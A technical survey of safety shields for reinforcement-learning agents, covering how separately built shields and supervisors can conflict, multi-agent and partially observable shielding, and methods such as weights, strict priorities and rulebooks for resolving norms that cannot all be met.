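Shields A and B both allow left, A and C both allow right, and B and C both allow stay, but no action is allowed by all three. Checking the shields in pairs would therefore not reveal that the agent has no permitted action. Checking larger groups can fail in the same way. If ten shields each block a different one of ten actions, any nine of them leave one action available, but all ten together leave none.

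*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines the combination only for shields that allow at least one common action in every state. The condition covers every state because an action that all the shields allow now may lead to a state where they have no allowed action in common.

For example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with an exit at each end. A one-way door leads into cell 3. A red ghost crosses the corridor from left to right and a blue ghost from right to left, each moving one cell per step. The agent moves at most one cell per step, and it must not share a cell or swap places with either ghost. The agent has one shield per ghost.

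| Agent | Red ghost | Blue ghost | Red ghost's shield allows | Blue ghost's shield allows | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | about to enter cell 1 | about to enter cell 5 | enter, wait | enter, wait | enter, wait |
| Cell 3 | cell 1 | cell 5 | stay, right | stay, left | stay |
| Cell 3 | cell 2 | cell 4 | right | left | none |

The red ghost's shield lets the agent enter because the agent can still leave on the right, and the blue ghost's shield lets it enter because it can still leave on the left. Each shield relies on an exit that the other will block. A joint shield would have kept the agent outside.

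### When separate shields are enough

If the shields always allow at least one action in common, combining them allows exactly the same actions as the least restrictive joint shield. This assumes that every shield reads the full state and allows every action after which the agent can still keep that shield's rule forever. A joint shield must block any action that one of these shields blocks, because keeping all the rules requires keeping each one. It can allow every shared action, because the agent can then keep choosing shared actions without ever breaking a rule. As long as a shared action always exists, the agent loses safe behaviour only if the separate shields read less than the full state or each control only part of the action.

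There are three main ways to make sure that a shared action always exists.

Shields are simplest to combine when each rule concerns one component, each component has its own actions, and no component affects how another moves. The shields then restrict different parts of the agent's action, so any allowed move of one component can be combined with any allowed move of another. An example is a pair of robot arms bolted to separate tables, out of each other's reach. The joints of the half-cheetah fail the last condition because they all move the same body.

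Another option is to check the combined filter before using it. The check repeatedly deletes states, as a classical shield's construction does, but it starts from the states in which the shields share no action and considers only shared actions. In the corridor, it first deletes the state with the ghosts in cells 2 and 4, then the one with the ghosts in cells 1 and 5, and finally blocks "enter" at the door. The result is the joint shield. However, the check searches combinations of the shields' states, so it can require much of the computation that the split was meant to avoid.

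The designer can also write down what each part may assume about the others, and make another part responsible for each assumption. This replaces the search through combinations, but someone has to find suitable assumptions.

### Supervisors that do not conflict

Control theorists studied this problem decades before anyone applied shields to reinforcement learning. In their setting, a supervisor watches a system's events and can disable the controllable ones, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. Wonham and Ramadge (1988), in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, asked when separate supervisors can enforce several restrictions at once.

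Two supervisors are nonconflicting if every partial run that both permit can continue to a complete run that both permit. Ramadge and Wonham's survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, states that combining nonconflicting supervisors never prevents the system from completing its task. If each supervisor is also the least restrictive one for its own rule, the pair is as permissive as the best single supervisor for both rules.

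The survey also notes that two sets of runs never conflict if each set contains every beginning of its runs. Pure safety rules have this property, but shields for them can still conflict. A supervisor may disable every controllable event and let the system halt, which violates no safety rule, whereas an agent in an MDP has to act at every step. Shields must therefore always leave some action available, which corresponds to the supervisors' requirement that the system can always complete its task.

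Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a factory in which two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, the third machine must not take a part from an empty buffer, the first two machines must be repaired in the order in which they broke down, and the third has priority for repairs. A single supervisor for all four rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. Four small supervisors, one per rule, have exactly the same effect. The one that prevents overflow tracks the number of empty slots minus the number of the first two machines that are working, and lets neither start when the result is zero. It reserves a slot when a machine starts because it cannot stop the machine from finishing.

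If two rules have automata with n states each and the system has m states, checking whether a supervisor can enforce the combined rule takes time that grows with n²m, while checking the rules separately takes time that grows with nm. This comparison leaves out the test for conflict, which can take a long time. *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2005) shows that many problems in supervising systems made of several automata are PSPACE-complete, as is the search for a history that satisfies every rule.

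If supervisors conflict, engineers can add a coordinator that disables additional events. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune set out requirements for such coordinators and reduce the work by using simplified models that preserve the conflicts.

Sometimes the structure of the rules makes all this unnecessary. In *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020) consider systems whose components share no events and whose rules have the form "this event needs that condition". They draw a graph that links each component to the components its rules mention. If the graph has no cycles and the models meet some easily checked conditions, the rules already form a correct and least restrictive supervisor.

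A cycle of dependencies between components can mean that they block each other. For example, if a gate may open only when a lamp is green, and the lamp may turn green only when the gate is open, neither can ever happen. Only the components on a cycle need a calculated supervisor. Goorden and colleagues used this method on a model of a road tunnel for which existing algorithms had failed.

### One calculation per adversary

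Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, assess the risk from each adversary separately. Their agent collects dots in Pac-Man or packages in a warehouse, and the adversaries are ghosts or other vehicles, whose movements the researchers estimate from observation. For each action and each adversary, they calculate the lowest collision probability the agent can achieve within ten steps of taking that action. They then combine each action's probabilities as if the collisions were independent, so risks of 10% and 20% from two adversaries give a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

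The resulting δ-shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available. But the guarantee is only relative to the safest action, and it covers only the next ten steps.

The independence assumption holds if the agent's path is fixed and the ghosts do not react to each other. It can fail when the agent chooses its path in response to both ghosts. Once the agent is inside the corridor, it can avoid the red ghost by leaving on the right or the blue ghost by leaving on the left, so the lowest risk of meeting each ghost, taken separately, is zero. The combined figure is therefore also zero, although a collision is certain.

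In Jansen and colleagues' model, the combined figure can underestimate the lowest risk but never overestimate it. The ghosts move independently of each other once the agent has moved, so working backwards from the last step shows that the best chance of escaping both is at most the product of the best chances of escaping each.

This error can make the shield harmful. Suppose waiting outside the corridor carries a 1% risk. Entering appears to carry none, so the δ-shield blocks waiting and forces the agent into the trap. A joint calculation would allow the agent to wait.

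Jansen and colleagues compared agents with and without the shield over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Average score: without, with | Games won: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360, 535 | 4%, 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196, 254 | 4%, 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221, −41 | 1%, 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129, 340 | 0%, 0% |

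In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

The shield clearly helped, but only three of the four mazes test the combination, since the smallest has a single ghost. Jansen and colleagues attribute the low win rates with three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep the agent from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, because a calculation that considers one ghost at a time can miss the danger of being surrounded. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they include no shield calculated for all the ghosts together.

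Much of the computational saving comes from steps other than building the filters separately. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not safety, reduces one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Handling each adversary and each position separately, and looking only ten steps ahead, then reduces the work to many problems of about a million states each.

### Regions with a handover at the border

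*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presents two ways to keep several agents from colliding. One uses a joint shield for all of them. The other, factored shielding, divides the map into regions, and each region's shield checks only the agents inside it or at its border.

An agent can cross a border between regions only if the shields of both regions allow the move. Otherwise it stays where it is. Because the new region's shield may block the move, the old region's shield must not let another agent into the cell until the first has left. This guarantee allows the new region's shield to assume that it can safely block any agent from entering.

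The method assumes that staying put is safe. That is reasonable for robots on a grid but not for the vehicle that needed ten cells to brake from speed 5. For such a vehicle, the designer would have to arrange the handover well before the border.

The handover also rules out some safe moves. If two robots cross a border in single file, a joint shield can let both advance in the same step, but with factored shields the second robot must wait until the first has crossed.

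ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both versions on four maps with two agents, using regions of 3 × 3 cells. The results come from ten evaluation runs after training, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps: no shield, joint, factored | Reward: no shield, joint, factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7, 7.0, 7.3 | 89.5, 93.9, 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0, 12.1, 13.2 | 89.0, 88.4, 84.9 |
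| MIT | 18 | 42.9, 28.4, 30.0 | 30.4, 73.9, 38.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0, 12.0, 14.0 | 84.8, 88.4, 83.8 |

Agents never collided with each other under either kind of shield, whereas unshielded agents did on every map. Agents took 0.3 to 2.1 more steps with factored shields than with the joint shield, which fits the explanation that handovers cause delays. On the MIT map, however, the reward was 36 points lower with only 1.6 extra steps, and an ordinary step subtracts one point. Most of that loss must have another cause, perhaps collisions with walls, which subtract ten points each.

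The joint shield could not be computed for more than two agents on these maps. Factored shields handled four agents in two other environments and took less than two minutes to build for each example. Over 20,000 training runs, the factored shields reduced the average number of collisions from 207 to zero in one environment and from 14,419 to zero in the other. Unshielded agents earned more reward than shielded ones in the second environment.

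Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents under factored shields can get stuck at the borders between shields, because neighbouring shields do not share information and reject valid moves. To prevent this, they merge the shields of agents that come close to each other. Brorholt and colleagues object that the merged shields look ahead only a fixed number of steps and so cannot guarantee safety after those steps.

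### One shield per agent

Brorholt and colleagues give every agent its own shield, and the agents don't need to communicate while running. Each shield restricts only its own agent, so the lists cannot clash as A, B and C did. But if a shield has to be safe whatever the other agents do, it may have no safe action to allow.

The main example is a line of cars. Each car except the front one is an agent that can brake, accelerate or hold its speed, and must keep between 0 and 200 metres behind the car ahead. A crash brings both cars to a standstill. No shield acting alone can keep a middle car safe, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to follow the car in front.

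Each car's shield is designed on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, and every other shield relies only on guarantees from cars further back. Without this ordering, two agents could each be judged safe on the assumption that the other is, which would not prove that either is safe.

| Calculation | Time |
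|---|---|
| Joint shield for three cars, full range of 200 metres | less than 3% complete after 12 hours |
| Joint shield for three cars, range reduced to 50 metres | 78 minutes |
| Separate shields for three cars, range of 50 metres | 3 seconds |
| One agent's shield for the full range, reused for ten cars | 6.5 seconds |

A joint shield could permit smaller gaps by making two cars brake in the same step, whereas a separate shield must leave enough room for the car ahead to brake without warning. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that joint shields may permit more but do not measure how much more.

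They also trained the cars one at a time, starting with those whose behaviour does not depend on the others. Performance was measured by the total distance between cars, where lower is better. This method scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for cars that chose randomly among the allowed actions. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents, scored 16,854 without a shield by driving the cars very close together and accepting some risk of a crash. Part of the difference may be due to the shields excluding some safe behaviour, and part is due to their preventing crashes.

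The second example, a chemical plant, shows how building shields separately can require a stricter specification. Ten units pass liquid to one another and on to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of these two tanks cannot meet its consumer's demand unless the units before it keep supplying liquid. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require that none of the ten tanks run dry, although the original specification lets eight of them do so. The separate shields took less than a second to compute, whereas computing a joint shield was infeasible.

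*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) tries to recover some of this lost behaviour. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. A joint shield allows the other three pairs. If each agent is limited to actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, so only one pair remains. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 may choose either, which leaves two pairs. Giving each agent its own fixed list of allowed actions can't allow all three safe pairs without also allowing the unsafe one.

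The best promise depends on the reward. Adalat and colleagues build a library of sets of promises, with one promise per agent in each set, and let the team learn which set yields the most reward. The promises in a set may depend on one another in a circle, because a single calculation checks the whole set before use. Checking them together removes the need for a fixed order but brings back some of the computational burden of a joint calculation. The team can recover the best safe deterministic behaviour only if the library contains promises that allow it.

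### Shields for an agent that cannot see its exact position

An agent with poor sensors may not know which state it is in. Its shield then has to track every state that is still possible and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of possible states, so the calculation quickly becomes too large.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid. Each part has its own shield, which tracks only the possible positions inside it. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. The table compares the computing times for these shields and for a single shield, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

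| Environment | States | Single shield | Separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze with traps, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, size 20 | 401 | not finished | 1,605 s |
| Rover that must refuel, largest version | 4,609 | not finished | 860 s |
| Escape from a faster robot, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception of a robot, size 16 | 49,235 | not finished | 4,601 s |

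Carr and colleagues describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. If size means the number of states, their results support a smaller figure. The largest environment whose size they state has about five times as many states as the largest one that the single shield completed.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the parts cover the whole environment, the combined shield never lets the agent enter a forbidden state. The proof shows that any action that appears on every list is safe for one more step, but not that such an action always exists. There are two ways it might not exist.

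One problem arises when the agent can't tell which of two cells it is in and the cells lie in different quadrants. If only left is safe in one cell and only right is safe in the other, the two quadrants' shields have no allowed action in common. A single shield covering both quadrants would have prevented the agent from becoming so uncertain.

Crossing the border between quadrants can also be unsafe. Each quadrant's calculation treats the cells just outside it as places where the run ends. Suppose every move from an icy cell just across the border slides into a trap. The first quadrant's shield lets the agent step onto that cell because it is not itself a trap, and the next quadrant's shield then has no safe action to allow. To prevent this, every cell through which the agent can enter a quadrant must have a safe continuation there. Carr and colleagues start some quadrants' calculations from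 these entry cells, which would be enough if a safe policy exists from all of them, but the theorem does not include this condition.

No violations occurred in the experiments.

| | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
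| Separate shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The separate shields slowed learning at first but did not lower the final success rate. One likely reason for the slower start is that a quadrant's shield may have to account for positions that the agent's history rules out. It then blocks safe actions that a single shield, which tracks the agent from the start of the run, would allow.

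## Constraints that cannot all be met

When separately built shields allow no action in common, a single shield built from all the rules can sometimes still enforce every one. In other cases, the agent will break a rule whatever it does, and the designer has to decide which rule it may break.

### Contradictions, unsuitable environments and bad luck

Suppose a second rule requires the corridor robot to be on the carpet within two steps of standing on the wet cell, which the existing rule forbids. Once the robot has stood on the wet cell, it cannot satisfy both rules, whatever the building's layout. A search through the combined states of the two recognisers finds this contradiction without a model of the corridor.

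*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) sorts conflicts between rules by how far the required and forbidden behaviours overlap. The two behaviours can be the same, one can include the other, or they can partly overlap. One example is a duty to help your sister combined with a ban on helping her cook. Recognisers for these two rules would conflict only if cooking were all she needed help with, because any other help would satisfy both.

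If the second rule is instead a deadline requiring the robot to reach the goal within four steps, the two rules are incompatible only because of this corridor. The quickest safe route takes five steps, so the robot must either cross the carpet too early or arrive late. In a corridor without a wet cell, it could satisfy both rules.

With a deadline of five steps, the robot can keep both rules. But suppose its first move has a one-in-ten chance of failing and leaving it at the start. If the move fails, the robot has four steps left and faces the same choice as before, even though the rules were compatible when the run began.

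With either deadline, the corridor's start is outside a classical shield's winning region (*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls it the winning set), because the calculation allows the environment to make the first move fail. But the best chance of keeping both rules is zero with the four-step deadline and 90% with the five-step deadline.

### When every policy scores zero

When no policy can keep all the rules, maximising the probability of keeping them all gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. With the four-step deadline, a robot that walks straight through breaks the carpet rule once, a robot that waits once arrives one step late, and a third robot never moves. Each has zero probability of keeping both rules, so all three policies count as optimal. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, identify this as the reason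 existing planning methods cannot handle conflicts.

The five-step deadline has the same problem in one run out of ten. After the first move fails, every continuation scores zero, so the method gives no basis for choosing what the robot does next. Cost limits also don't help. If both limits are zero, no policy satisfies them, and the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising for any limit that the agent continues to exceed.

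Kasenberg and Scheutz note that in the standard logic of obligation, a single conflict between obligations implies that everything is obligatory. Separate recognisers avoid this because each one checks its own rule regardless of the others.

### Keeping or suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz call their rules norms. Each norm has a temporal-logic formula, an automaton compiled from it, and a weight w that represents its importance. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm:

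- If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the token as usual and the agent pays nothing.
- If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent pays w.

The violation cost of a run is the discounted sum of these penalties. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost among those that satisfy each norm on the steps that norm's automaton reads. The automata read infinite runs, so a norm can also be a liveness property.

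With the four-step deadline, the corridor robot can suspend the carpet rule for the step onto the carpet, or suspend the deadline for one step while it waits. Each choice incurs one penalty, so the better choice depends on the constraints' weights and, slightly, on discounting. Waiting a second time would incur a second penalty, so the robot still benefits from hurrying when it is already late. It would not if the deadline's recogniser stayed permanently in a violation state.

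The agent must choose between keeping and suspending a constraint before it knows where its action will lead, so an unlucky step can put an automaton in a state from which it can never accept. At every step, the agent therefore reconsiders its earlier choices and looks for the set of past suspensions that fits what has happened and has the lowest total penalty, including expected future penalties.

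Under the dithering rule, for example, if a joint moves left, right, left, right, suspending the rule at the fourth move incurs the lowest penalty, because discounting makes later penalties smaller. But this leaves the automaton in LRL, so if the joint moves right again, the automaton registers another violation even though the joint has stopped alternating. Suspending the rule at the third move instead avoids this, because the automaton then reads left, right, right, right, and one suspension is enough.

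Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum robot in two rooms, with a human who moves between them and makes messes. The discount factor was 0.99, and there were four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).
- Do not talk to humans while they are speaking (weight 5).

| Scenario | Norms in force | Options, with their costs where reported | What the robot does |
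|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning | Cleaning | Stop to recharge from time to time, or run flat and never clean again | Recharges |
| A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Cleaning, damage | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum it: 200 | Waits, and cleans the other room if needed |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the human | Cleaning, damage, injury | Ignore it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum it: 200 | Vacuums the glass and is damaged |
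| Broken glass, with a human who may be on the phone | All four | Warn the human and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum it: 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

In the third scenario, the human has a 0.125 probability per step of entering the room where the glass is, so the penalty for ignoring the glass is 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. In the fourth, the human has a 0.8 probability of still being on the phone when the robot arrives. The penalty for interrupting is therefore 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

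The first three choices are sensible, but the fourth depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, a permanently dirty room carries only the same total penalty as 100 undiscounted dirty steps. At 0.996, the equivalent would be 250 steps, and the robot would vacuum the glass even though the weights are unchanged. Discounting at 0.99 also makes an injury certain to happen in 528 steps count for slightly less than damage to the robot now.

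Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but point out that a fixed time horizon would be similarly short-sighted and that an average cost per step would ignore temporary violations altogether. The method also requires known transition probabilities, and the number of states and actions multiplies with each norm. With four norms, every ordinary action comes in 16 versions. The scenarios show that the robot's choices follow from its weights, but they give little evidence of how the method would work with dozens of norms.

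An agent can also drop a norm permanently. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) initially assumes that it must, and looks for the most important set of norms that don't conflict. In the puddle scenario, such an agent would stop cleaning altogether to avoid a conflict that lasts three steps.

### Strict priorities and rulebooks

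The main alternative to weights is a strict order, in which a lower rule matters only when the options tie on every higher rule. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) combines the two approaches. In minimum-violation planning, a vehicle must reach its goal even if it has to break rules on the way, for example by leaving its lane to pass an obstacle. Each safety rule has its own automaton and weight. A journey's level of unsafety for a rule is the rule's weight multiplied by the least time that would have to be erased from the journey for the rest to satisfy the rule. This is close to Kasenberg and Scheutz's suspension cost, but without randomness or discounting. The planner adds these levels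 within each priority class and compares the classes in strict order. It then picks the fastest of the least unsafe journeys.

In the driving example in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, avoiding collisions has the highest priority, followed by staying on the road, and then by keeping clear of other vehicles and staying in lane, which share the third class. If each rule depends only on the current and next states, the planner can attach the penalties for violations to the vehicle's transitions and run an ordinary shortest-path search without building the product of the automata.

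Rulebooks let the designer leave some priorities open. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left incomparable. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, this gives the strict order used in minimum-violation planning.

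In a rulebook, no outcome is infeasible, because a car that cannot avoid a collision still has to do something. Censi and colleagues therefore advise against rules that only register whether a violation has occurred. If a speed-limit rule assigns a violation score of 1 to any speeding, a car that has already exceeded the limit gains nothing by slowing down. Measuring the time spent above the limit solves this. A recogniser that penalises a violation once and then stays in its violation state has the same defect as the rule that always assigns 1.

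### Many small violations against one grave one

These methods differ most when a long series of minor violations would prevent a serious one. Suppose the vacuum robot can avoid one step of damage only by leaving a room dirty for 100 steps, or for 1,000 steps in a harder case. The weights are 200 for damage and 1 for each dirty step.

| Method | 100 dirty steps or one step of damage | 1,000 dirty steps or one step of damage |
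|---|---|---|
| Weights, no discounting | Dirty room | Damage |
| Weights, discount factor 0.99 | Dirty room | Dirty room |
| Minimum-violation planning, both rules in one class | Dirty room | Damage |
| Minimum-violation planning, damage in a higher class | Dirty room | Dirty room |
| Rulebook, damage ranked above dirt | Dirty room | Dirty room |
| Rulebook, rules incomparable | Either | Either |

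Discounted weights give the same answers as a strict order here because even a permanently dirty room adds at most 100 to the total penalty. Suspending the other three norms forever would add at most 20,600, which is less than the penalty for a certain and immediate injury.

The argument for weights is that they make the trade-offs explicit. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's numbers, the robot should accept a step of damage to prevent an injury risk above 200/40,000, or 0.5%, but not to prevent a smaller one. Anyone who thinks that threshold is too high can change the weights. The objection is that the same numbers imply exchanges that few people would endorse. Without discounting, slightly more than 40,000 dirty steps outweigh an injury. A larger weight on injury raises this number, but some number of dirty steps will still outweigh an injury.

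Under a strict order, no amount of cleaning can justify an injury. But nearly every action slightly changes the risk of serious harm, so the top rule decides almost everything and the lower rules have almost no effect. The order itself can also give harsh results. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. Taken literally, this means the car should accept a severe collision that is someone else's fault to avoid a slight one that is its own.

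*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses the problem of small risks by giving each rule a threshold. Risks below the threshold count as equally acceptable, and the next rule decides between them. In the paper's example, a car drives at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. Avoiding collisions ranks first and keeping to the lane second. The remaining rules, on traffic flow and passenger comfort, are not ranked against each other.

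| Manoeuvre | Probability of a collision | Lower rules it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by one metre | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing down gently carries the highest risk of a collision because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If a collision probability of 0.1% is acceptable, the car should keep going. If no risk is acceptable, it should move over if the lane-keeping threshold permits a deviation of one metre, and brake hard otherwise.

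Thresholds make a strict order usable, but they bring back the trade-offs it was supposed to exclude. In this example, the car takes a 0.1% chance of hitting someone for a smoother journey. The trade-off also changes abruptly at the threshold, because a tiny gain in comfort justifies additional risk just below it but no gain does just above it. Weights avoid this jump, whereas thresholds limit the risk that minor gains can justify. For grave harms, that limit seems more important than avoiding the jump, provided that someone chooses it deliberately.

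### Evidence from driving simulations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct experimental comparison in *LexiSafe*, training a simulated car on recorded data. Their method first reduces crashes, then speeding, and only then increases reward. It met the limits for both, and did so again when speeding came before crashes. The rival method subtracted weighted penalties from the reward, with a weight of 1 for speeding and between 10 and 5,000 for crashes. It produced no satisfactory policy, and a larger crash weight did not reliably reduce violations.

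This adds to the earlier evidence that penalty weights are hard to tune, but it does not show that strict orders resolve conflicts better, because the car could meet both limits at once and never had to break one to meet the other. *LexiSafe* also uses Lagrange multipliers to stop the later stages of training from undoing the earlier ones. Some of its advantage may come from these multipliers, which the rival method lacked.

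Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, plans a merge onto a motorway under four levels of rules: avoid collisions, do not force the car behind to brake, keep a three-second gap, and drive comfortably. The initial plan met the collision threshold but made the car behind brake too hard. The search found a plan without this problem in less than a millisecond and reached its final plan within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the simulations that estimate the risks, and each search needed about 370 simulation results. The method's bounds on how far a plan is from the best one assume a known limit on how quickly risk changes between plans. The experiment only estimated this limit from samples.

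That experiment merges the rules about hitting the car in front and the car behind by taking the larger violation, which can change the designer's priorities. If two plans are equally bad for the car in front, but one is worse for the car behind, the merged rule can rate them equally, and the choice then depends on comfort. Under the original rulebook, the less harmful plan always ranks higher. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the merged score to rise whenever either violation does, as a weighted sum does. The collision rule was unaffected in this run because the initial plan already met the rule's threshold.

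### A record of what the agent gave up

With separate recognisers, an agent that breaks one rule can still follow the others. If a single automaton sends every violation to the same permanent state, the vacuum robot can no longer track any of the four norms once one room is dirty. Separate recognisers also record when the agent broke each norm and for how long. In the scenario with the phone call, they divide the total cost of 103.96 as follows.

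| Norm | When the robot suspends it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | At every step, permanently | 100 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | For one step, if the call is still going on | 3.96 |
| Do not get damaged | Never | 0 |
| Do not injure humans | Never | 0 |

In the record, nearly all the penalty comes from the glass that the robot never cleans up, and this part also depends most on the discount factor. Someone who saw only the robot's behaviour might focus on the interruption instead.

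The time of a suspension can depend partly on how penalties are counted. If the corridor robot crosses the carpet too early, suspending the rule either on the wet cell or on the carpet would account for the violation with a single penalty. Discounting selects the later one. A useful log would therefore keep the original tokens as well as the suspensions.

The recognisers' states also don't show who caused a conflict. With the five-step deadline, a robot that wastes its first step and one whose first move fails end up in the same position, with their recognisers in the same states. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) deals with a related problem, norm avoidance, and suggests a test for responsibility. If no available action would have made overriding a norm less likely, there is reason not to hold the agent responsible. Only the robot whose move failed meets this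 condition, but telling the two apart requires a record of their actions.
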